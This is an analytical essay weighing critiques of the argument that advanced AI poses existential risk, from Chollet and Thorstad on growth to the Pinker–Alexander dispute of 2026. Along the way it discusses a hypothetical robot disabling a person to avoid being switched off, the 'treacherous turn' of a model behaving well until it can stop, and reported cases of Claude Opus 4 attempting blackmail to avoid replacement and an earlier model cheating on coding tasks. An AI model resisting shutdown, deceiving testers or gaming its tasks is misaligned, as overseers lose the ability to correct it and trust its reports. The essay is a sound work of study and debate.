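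Chollet's better argument is about what happens when such a machine gets going. He doesn't deny that a system can improve itself. Chollet, in *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a podcast interview, calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and says that it typically produces no explosion, because speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. A made-up case shows the size of the effect. Suppose thinking takes 90 per cent of the time in AI research and waiting for experiments takes the rest, and AI makes the thinking 1,000 times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

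1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 9.9

Thinking a million times faster would raise this only to 10. To go further, someone has to shorten the experiments.

Some of Chollet's opponents accept his argument that bottlenecks slow growth. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* dismissed most of his essay, including the claim that computers have become only slightly more useful despite enormous gains in power, but called the passage on bottlenecks a valid argument. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued at academic length that growth would slow. The argument is a good objection to the fastest form of the intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that growth must stop near the human level. Research at ten times the present speed would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

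Yudkowsky answered in part that self-improvement is only one way for a system to gain ability quickly. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero taught itself from scratch in three days to play far better than any human, without a seed AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines must absorb human culture at a human pace. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it against itself at any speed, whereas Chollet's bottlenecks are in parts of the world that lack these features.

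A recent essay in the magazine Persuasion repeats both of Chollet's objections in a looser form. Its author compares intelligence to beauty, a judgement that nobody can measure, and argues that no process of improvement can accelerate for ever, because nearly all processes settle into an equilibrium. The advocates can accept that improvement will level off, as long as it does so well above the human level. Cegłowski recognised this in 2016 when he wrote that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knew which.

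### A wish to dominate

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argue that humans want to dominate because they descend from social apes that competed for rank, and that intelligence by itself doesn't produce that desire. AI never had to evolve, they say, so it won't want to rule unless somebody builds that desire in. Steven Pinker has argued much the same.

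They may well be right about apes. But neither Omohundro nor Bostrom assumes a desire to dominate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who shares their concern, said so in a public argument with LeCun and Zador on Facebook. His example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that puts that person out of action first. Let the coffee be worth R to the robot, let p be the chance that the person would otherwise interfere, and let c be whatever pressing the button costs it. The robot does better by pressing whenever

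p × R > c

If nobody thought to assign a cost to pressing the button, c is zero, and any chance of interference is enough to make pressing it worthwhile. With a reward R of 1 and a probability of interference p of 0.01, pressing raises the expected reward from 0.99 to 1. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the system doesn't need any interest in power to act this way.

LeCun then shifted to a better position, arguing that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people would add more safeguards whenever it misbehaved. In the example, any c above 0.01 keeps the robot from pressing the button. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, no longer set its system to maximise clicks, and Russell asked why it had stopped. His point was that clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and found out afterwards.

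The article therefore fails the accuracy check, because it refutes a premise that the main advocates don't hold. LeCun's later position passes, and it depends on whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. Facebook's system did nothing to stop its engineers from changing its objective. The advocates fear a machine that understands that a correction is coming and, like the coffee robot, can better achieve its objective by preventing that correction.

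### Wanting without consciousness

Russell speaks of a robot doing better by taking some actions than others, and some philosophers think this wording hides the mistake in the argument. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book for the New York Review of Books, John Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols and has no beliefs or desires of its own. The fear that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us depends on the malice being real, he argued, and it can't be real without consciousness. WGBH's *the ethics of the singularity* (2015) makes a similar complaint about the AI of the day, arguing that the intelligence and agency on display in Apple's assistant Siri belong to its makers and that nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba.

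The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu updated the objection in The Hinternet after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He accuses AI's "enthusiasts", among whom he includes both of them, of changing their position over the past couple of years. He says they used to predict that machines would develop malign intentions and now insist that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions at all. He thinks much of the book makes sense only if the machines become conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." Smith-Ruiu replies that whether a machine really wants anything matters for prediction.

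The history doesn't fit his charge. Omohundro's 2008 chess robot had no malice. In 2017, MIRI told Cegłowski that consciousness and problem-solving seem to be separate mysteries, and that people might build an AI that pursues goals flexibly without making it conscious. The advocates may be wrong about this, but they didn't adopt the position recently to escape criticism.

The argument also doesn't require a machine to want things in Searle's sense. A player who leaves his queen undefended against Stockfish can correctly predict that the program will take it, whether or not Stockfish feels anything. The argument does require a system that keeps finding actions that lead to a particular result, even when people get in the way. Karnofsky's objection counts against the argument because he doubted that advanced AI had to work like that, whereas Searle's is about what it would be like, if anything,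 to be such a machine.

Smith-Ruiu could still be right that consciousness affects behaviour. Perhaps no unconscious system can make long-range plans in an unfamiliar world. But he would need to name an ability that a dangerous AI must have and explain why an unconscious machine can't have it. Searle did neither. He granted that an unconscious computer could fly aeroplanes and drive cars, and such a machine can kill people without meaning to.

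## Academic papers on growth, goals and testability

Critics of the case for AI risk have written many columns but few journal articles. Swoboda and colleagues complained in 2025 that hardly any scholarly work sets out the case against AI risk rigorously, and they named a paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. The academic critiques are narrower than Searle's or Cegłowski's. Each critic disputes one step in the case for AI risk and grants most of the others for the sake of argument, so a reader can see what would follow if the critic were right.

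### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving machines will then pull far ahead of people at an accelerating rate.

The growth would have to be extraordinarily fast. An intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubled every two years would need twenty. Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that also assumed hyperbolic growth and predicted an infinite world population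 by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Whether self-improvement accelerates or fades depends on how each round's gain compares with the previous one. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 100 on some scale, and its first round of self-improvement adds 10 (all these numbers are invented). If each gain is 1.2 times the one before, the gains run 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing without limit. If each gain is only 0.8 times the one before, they run 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the AI's ability never passes 150. Thorstad expects something closer to the last row of the table, where the ratio starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.05 each round.

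| Each gain compared with the last | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 134 | 145 | 149 |
| the same | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 1.2 times | 174 | 360 | 1,967 |
| 1.2 times at first, then falling | 167 | 232 | 251 |

After five rounds, the loop that will run away has reached 174 and the one that will stall has reached 167, so an observer could hardly tell them apart. A period of accelerating progress therefore doesn't show that the acceleration will last. Thorstad criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers on this point. Chalmers had argued that better designers produce proportionately better designs, and his evidence was that Alan Turing, supposedly only a little better at design than the average person, helped to produce the computer. That is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

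The length of the rounds matters too. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. But if the gains shrink with each round, faster rounds only make the AI reach its ceiling sooner.

Thorstad expects the gains to shrink, even if machines do the research, because discoveries get harder to make, just as fish in a deep pond get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991 developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware every two years from 1971 to 2014 (the trend known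 as Moore's law), but the research effort needed rose eighteenfold.

He repeats Chollet's point about bottlenecks and adds that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence did grow in proportion to hardware, the computers of 2022 would be 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

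The best reply accepts that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that several defenders of the explosion already build this into their models. They can afford to, because the supply of researchers would be growing as well, and his own figure for chips shows how much difference that could make. An eighteenfold rise over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the last. Now suppose that the researchers are programs running on those chips. Each doubling of capacity doubles the workforce, while the next doubling needs 1.14 times the work, so it takes this fraction of the time:

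1.14 / 2 = 0.57

If the first doubling took two years, all the later ones combined would take less than three. That isn't credible, because companies still have to build factories and transistors can't shrink forever. So the fishing argument is weaker than it looks, at least for chips, and Thorstad's case rests more on the bottlenecks and physical limits. It also rests on his doubt that doubling hardware makes an AI researcher close to twice as productive.

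The strength of the loop depends on how much more research AI makes possible and how much more research the next improvement requires. A company that finds its programmers write twice as much code with AI's help has measured only part of the first quantity. Thorstad's historical figures don't settle the question either, because they come from fields in which people did the research.

If growth is slow, the advocates have more to explain. Thorstad asks why one AI would end up in charge of the world when its rivals had time to catch up. He also asks how an AI without overwhelming powers could destroy humanity, when even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. These questions are harder for Yudkowsky and the Bostrom of 2014 than for Alexander, who already expects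 many generations of intermediate systems.

### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, but more of it. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has.

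People with general intelligence sometimes think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips might start to wonder whether paperclips matter, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same. A machine with purely instrumental intelligence would never question its goals, but it might not be dangerous either. A chess program can beat every human without any information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about more than the game and realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off.

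Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that had got that far would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". They say that, on the advocates' account, the same program can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they find the distinction arbitrary. Unlike most critics, Cannon then went to the advocates for corrections, posting the argument on LessWrong under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* and asking readers to find anything he and Müller had missed.

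Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden who shares the advocates' worry, gave the fullest answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because stepping outside the game is itself a way to win it. In his view, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead, but it would judge the answer by the number of paperclips, so like Omohundro's chess robot it would usually keep its goal.

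A paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. In Häggström's example, the maximiser agrees to take up ecosystem preservation because a stronger AI offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for doing so and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it refuses.

Häggström compares the thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't have to the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent mind is less likely to arrive at that belief, because it is false. If "better" means "more games won" to the Go program, then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is also false for the program. It can consider the sentence as well as any philosopher can and reject it.

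This argument works only if "better" has no meaning that binds every thinker, as Häggström admits. He says most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. He also concedes that his defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable goals such as maximising paperclips are possible. Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. In his book, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality demands as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine might rebuild human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

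Häggström seems right that Müller and Cannon haven't found a fallacy. They also attribute to the advocates the view that any goal is as good as any other, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply. But their paper shows that the argument needs to assume a machine could understand morality perfectly without being motivated by it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a later paper in Philosophical Studies, challenges Häggström's mechanism more directly. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal doesn't break this rule, because the rule no longer applies to that goal. So a rational agent need not protect its goals. This may well be correct about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about a machine that ranks its options by expected paperclips, because the machine ranks them before it switches goals and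 will rank switching near the bottom.

### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test whether a superintelligence would probably try to survive and gather resources if, as advocates claim, it could want anything. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that it has desires and that, without careful planning, these amount to a random draw from all possible desires. He thinks a critic could fairly dispute both assumptions.

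Each way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how much Sia would like it. An act A gives each of those worlds some probability, P<sub>A</sub>(W), and a rational Sia picks the act with the highest expected value:

value of A = sum over all worlds of P<sub>A</sub>(W) × D(W)

Gallow draws the numbers D(W) independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average for every world. If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, because every set of desires that favours the first has an equally likely counterpart, with likes and dislikes reversed, that favours the second. This holds even if the first option is "stay alive" and the second is "let them switch me off".

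He does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose between one certain outcome and two different coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. The average of two random numbers is less often very high or very low than a single one, so the certain outcome is more often the best of the three options (and more often the worst). If the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve, she picks it about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias. The second bias is towards keeping her own desires, as Bostrom predicted.

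The remaining bias is towards acts that give her more choices later. If one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice among three, and her favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, she takes the second door three times in four. Gallow says this bias, which may sound like a desire for power, is not the same as a bias towards survival or resources, although the two can overlap in particular decisions. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

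Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference that, because certain things would help with most goals, intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with most of his goals, but he doesn't intend to try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent is likely to pursue. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to spend the afternoon taking over the dairy industry.

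The natural objection is that a machine with more resources could steer the world towards whatever it happened to like, so most random goals would favour getting resources early and using them later. When a reader raised this online, Gallow answered that it depends on whether Sia commits to a plan at the start or decides afresh at each step, and that he was not at all confident what she would do in the reader's case. This is a significant concession, because the advocates mostly worry about long plans.

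Gallow's way of drawing Sia's desires is also open to question. If how much she likes one world is unrelated to how much she likes a nearly identical one, she is unlikely to care about anything as simple as paperclips, because a paperclip maximiser likes almost every world better the more paperclips it contains. Nobody expects training to produce completely random likes and dislikes, and Gallow himself suggests that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something unrelated.

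So his result counts against the strong claim that the mere variety of possible goals makes catastrophe the default outcome, but it doesn't show that trained systems will leave people alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite Gallow, think the strength of the convergence arguments is still under investigation. They point out that states seek power but don't usually wipe out all their competitors, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Gallow concludes that nobody can easily identify the dangers of AI by reasoning alone, and he asks for more careful empirical work.

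### What good behaviour proves

An AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop, which is a problem for empirical work. Bostrom called that change the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*, and because of it years of good behaviour might prove very little. In the 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher, then a lecturer in law at Galway, compares Bostrom's reasoning to a move in the philosophy of religion.

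Atheists often point to suffering that seems to have no purpose, such as a fawn's slow death in a forest fire that nobody sees. Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the fact that suffering looks pointless is no evidence that it is. Their critics reply that this argument proves too much, because someone who really believed it couldn't be sure that putting out the fire was a good idea.

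Danaher thinks the warnings about AI could have similarly damaging effects on what people believe and do. Someone who distrusts good behaviour in principle may have no way to trust any sufficiently clever machine. He leaves open whether this reduces the advocates' position to absurdity or is one more reason to join them. He wants the debate to settle how strong a possibility must be before it counts, since it is nearly always possible that a machine is deceiving us.

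How far the comparison holds depends on what the machine is able to do. Let the chance that an AI has hostile goals be 30 per cent, and let a safe AI pass every test with probability 0.95. A hostile AI too simple to notice that someone is testing it might pass with probability 0.3. If the AI passes, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 12 per cent:

0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

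If a hostile AI recognises every test, it passes as often as a safe one, so the chance stays at 30 per cent. (These numbers are also invented.) Good behaviour is therefore evidence about weak systems, but it loses its value as systems become able to deceive. The advocates also have a better excuse than the sceptical theists, because they can explain why a hostile machine would hide its goals and researchers can at least try to look inside the machine.

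Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't be tested. The three run an AI company, and readers have disagreed about how that affects their judgement. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and don't demand the superintelligence itself as proof. They say the book's main chapter on misalignment offers a dialogue between aliens and the story of Mink but almost no research.

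The book's online supplement lists six kinds of evidence that AIs have "alien" drives, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, an earlier Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is rare and also recognisably human, since Hitler was a person. One reader of the essay found the evidence weak but still meaningful.

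The critics are right that a chatbot imitating Hitler is poor evidence of an alien mind. But it is some evidence for the premise in dispute, that developers can't reliably choose what goals a system ends up with, because nobody at xAI set out to build MechaHitler. A machine that blackmails people to avoid being replaced is also dangerous even if it learned the idea from novels.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about what goes on inside them. Barnett and colleagues respond by comparing the models to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, and many possible motives for sharing food are bad, but nobody takes the idea seriously without some specific sign of murder. The comparison is funny but unfair, since people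 know a great deal about their coworkers and have eaten many harmless cookies, while nobody has long experience with machines smarter than people.

Their stronger complaint is that the advocates explain every observation after the fact. Yudkowsky himself has taught on LessWrong that if seeing something would support a theory, then looking properly and not seeing it must count against the theory, at least a little. He and Soares say that the blackmail and the cheating are just what their theory predicts, which commits them to becoming less confident if such behaviour dwindles, unless they can show that newer systems are merely better at hiding it.

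A run of successful predictions about goals would be more decisive. Developers would predict from the training alone what a new system will pursue, then test it in situations unlike any in its training, including some where it really could get away with disobeying. If they kept being right as systems grew more capable, that would be strong evidence against the claim that training can't reliably determine a system's goals. It would also be strong evidence against the claim if researchers learned to read goals directly from the network and found the intended ones.

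Some of the advocates' claims can be tested against evidence, including several of the beliefs that MIRI listed in its reply to Cegłowski, such as the one about doubling times. On Alexander's account, it would be good news if systems well above human ability still had no consistent long-range goal.

The claim about what happens at the very end is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI is too weak to kill everybody before a certain point and that a mistake after it is fatal, so developers can try out their methods only before the point at which they have to work. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They say that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not nearly powerful enough to take over the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and fix problems. They also say that language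 models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as people noticed and fixed problems. That trend is at least testable, because later models could reverse it.

They also attack the book's comparison between training and evolution, in what may be the best part of the essay. Natural selection works only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. Children who grow up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too, although medieval Europe still had bankers after centuries of such teaching.

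### Three popular arguments

Barnett and colleagues dispute the advocates' evidence, whereas many popular critics object to the whole discussion of AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three of these critics' complaints as arguments with explicit premises and conclusions. One of the paper's seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The paper deliberately doesn't attribute its reconstructions to particular critics, so it can show that an argument is weak without showing that any particular critic made it in that form.

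According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment did rise, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and caused the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed a well-known statement about extinction, but so did academics, politicians and many others with no company to protect.

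This is a fair test, and the argument is weak on causation. A critic could still defend part of it by finding a particular law or budget that lost out because of worries about extinction.

The Argument from Human Frailty locates the danger in people's failings. Those failings could still lead to extinction, because accidents and misuse are one of the two routes to it that Swoboda and colleagues distinguish. They cite researchers who took an AI system designed to find medicines and easily repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Such a system can be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it has no goals of its own.

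The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument relies on people having chances to step in before a catastrophe, much as Barnett and colleagues' Microsoft example does. The number of chances depends on how fast AI improves, and there should be plenty if Thorstad is right about growth. But each is useful only if the people in charge can tell a safe system from an unsafe one that is waiting to act.

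## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander: one dispute followed from 2018 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written bestsellers on language, violence and progress, is probably the best-known popular critic of the case for AI risk. Bill Gates called his *Enlightenment Now* (2018) "my new favorite book of all time". One chapter covers existential threats, meaning dangers that could end civilisation or the human species. Pinker has returned to the view of AI he set out there several times since, most recently in autumn 2026 in an argument with Scott Alexander, who Pinker says agrees with him about almost everything else.

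### The chapter in Enlightenment Now

Pinker spends much of the chapter arguing that warnings can do harm. He says false alarms can themselves cause catastrophes. In his account, American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. He adds that people have a limited supply of money, brainpower and anxiety, so exotic dangers draw attention away from climate change and nuclear war.

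Pinker also worries that people who expect doom will give up. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Pinker gives no figure for the other respondents, so a reader can't tell whether the pessimists were more likely to agree.

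All of this could be true even if AI were very dangerous. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, accepted the worry about limited resources but thought it assumed its own conclusion, since AI deserves resources if and only if the risk is serious. Freitas-Groff added that a careful advocate can admit the probability is small and still justify modest spending.

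Pinker objects to the AI argument itself by saying that people who imagine a machine takeover are projecting alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. Besides this claim about people, he makes a claim about machines, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The advocates agree with that, but Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous without any such wish, a point that LeCun and Zador also overlooked in their later article. Humans didn't need to feel any rivalry with other species to wipe out many of them by clearing land for crops.

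The claim about people is about their motives. If it were true, it would explain why the fear appeals to some of them, but it would not weaken Omohundro's reasoning.

Critics also attacked the chapter's scholarship. Torres, who writes about existential risk, went through part of it sentence by sentence in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres complained that Pinker cited hardly any scholars in the field and relied on magazine articles, including one Torres had written for Salon. For example, Pinker says the greatest danger is that people will conclude that "humanity is screwed", a phrase from Kai Bird's New York Times review of a book about nuclear weapons. Bird meant that somebody would probably use such a weapon again. Torres is right that this is a poor source for a claim about existential threats in general. But the critique doesn't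 separate serious faults from trivial ones, such as the spelling of "Center" in an institute's name.

In a later article for Salon, Torres urged readers to search the book for "hidden — or perhaps intentionally concealed — errors". The biologist Jerry Coyne, who published Pinker's reply on his blog, called that article pugnacious in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Aaronson, who also knew about AI risk, read the book differently. He wrote in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* that the worst factual error he found was the misspelling of his name in the preface. The complaints about sources are a reason to check the chapter's citations, but they don't affect the alpha-male claim, which needs support from an argument more than from a citation.

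### Verbs, blunders and chains of assumptions

By 2022 the dispute extended to language models. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a long email discussion of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In Aaronson's summary, Pinker, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Hofstadter was also terrified of what such systems might become. Pinker then wrote an essay on the subject, which Aaronson posted on his blog with a response.

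A second round that summer was about superintelligence itself. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blog post sympathetic to Pinker, connects his position with his research on regular and irregular verbs. Pinker argued that English speakers remember "brought" as a separate word but make "walked" by adding an ending to "walk". So even the past tense, which looks like a single skill, involves two mechanisms that can fail separately. Someone who has studied such details for years will naturally ask what mechanism a superintelligence is supposed to have.

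In 2023 Pinker made a broader complaint in an email discussion about AI with the commentator Richard Hanania. He wrote that the people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. They begin with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another" until they are far from anything plausible. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted the passage in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, called it harsh but said his own view was not far from it.

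Pinker is right that uncertainty multiplies along a chain of premises, but how much depends on how likely each premise is. The table applies his point to the five premises in the case for AI risk. Each figure in the left column is the average chance that a premise holds if the earlier ones do.

| Average chance for each premise | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
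| 50% | 3% |
| 40% | 1% |

This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, who needs to give the premises an average probability of about 99 per cent to be as sure as he seems to be, but a much smaller one for Alexander. A person who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance still arrives at a 33 per cent risk, the same as Alexander's 2023 estimate. To reach 1 per cent this way, a critic has to argue that the premises are, on average, more likely false than true.

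Multiplying the probabilities of each step is also easy to abuse, because anyone can lengthen the chain by splitting one step into two. If a premise has a probability of 80 per cent, splitting it evenly gives two steps of about 89 per cent each. A critic who gives both steps 80 per cent lowers the total for no reason. And even if one chain fails, people aren't safe if the same disaster can happen in other ways.

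Pinker also says the advocates ignore "countless messy and unanticipatable nuisances" in the real world. That seems true of some takeover stories. But the nuisances would also hinder people trying to control an AI, so it isn't obvious which side they help.

### A duel in two letters

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying he would "delope", as duellists did when they fired into the ground to end a quarrel. He thinks formal debates reduce a complex question to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. His side had won the only one he took part in, but he didn't find it edifying. If money was involved,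 he preferred to bet on verifiable predictions.

Alexander soon replied with a letter. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on a stage. He then turned to Pinker's arguments, beginning with the one about intelligence. Pinker answered at great length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

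### What Pinker expected of language models

In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", on a line that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and then to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

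The advocates don't assume that a superintelligence would be omniscient, and it could still be ignorant of a great deal. The rest of the objection is stronger, and Alexander devotes most of his answer to it.

He starts with the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", by which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. At some point, he argues, the series will pass human beings. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. That is fair, but the lack of a reason to expect a ceiling there isn't evidence that the ceiling is somewhere else. Thorstad's doubts about how long growth can last also apply to the GPT series.

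Alexander then goes through Pinker's record. He dates Pinker's first doubts to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Marcus noted that models couldn't solve problems like adding one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve them, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily, and Alexander writes in the letter that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of that time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

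Alexander was right about the trophies. This matters because Pinker had treated the blunders as signs of what kind of mechanism a language model is, and larger models of broadly the same kind then stopped making them. But Alexander overstates when he says that Pinker seems, at each stage, to have found any further improvement implausible, since a person can doubt that something will improve exponentially and still expect it to improve.

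Pinker had already admitted part of this in his September letter. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he conceded that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. The report adds that many of the people driving the race to release them came from the group that had been warning about the risks.

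The concession about the companies may matter more than the one about the models. Pinker thinks the right response to AI is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. LeCun likewise relied on designers to put in safeguards. Such measures work only if companies adopt them or are made to, and reckless companies are less likely to adopt them.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

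Alexander's main evidence comes from Pinker's own field. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a single number called g, the general factor. Pinker himself has defended g in humans, as Alexander reminds him. In its simplest form the model is

score on a test = loading × g + whatever is specific to that test

The loading measures how closely a test follows g. If the scores and g are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and the share of each test's variance that g accounts for is the square of its loading. For example, two tests with loadings of 0.7 have a correlation of 0.49, and g accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in each.

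Alexander says that researchers have found a similar general factor in rats, and that Reader, Hager and Laland found one in primates. He also cites work that extends the finding to birds and then compares many kinds of animals, with the number of neurons as a possible explanation. But a general factor among rats means only that some rats do better than other rats on many different tasks. Only the comparisons between species support his remark that chimpanzees are smarter than mice or ants.

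For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. In the simple model, that means loadings of about 0.9 and correlations of about 0.8 between tests, which are higher than in the human example. The research group Epoch AI publishes a combined score on similar principles, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander describes as a sort of IQ for AI.

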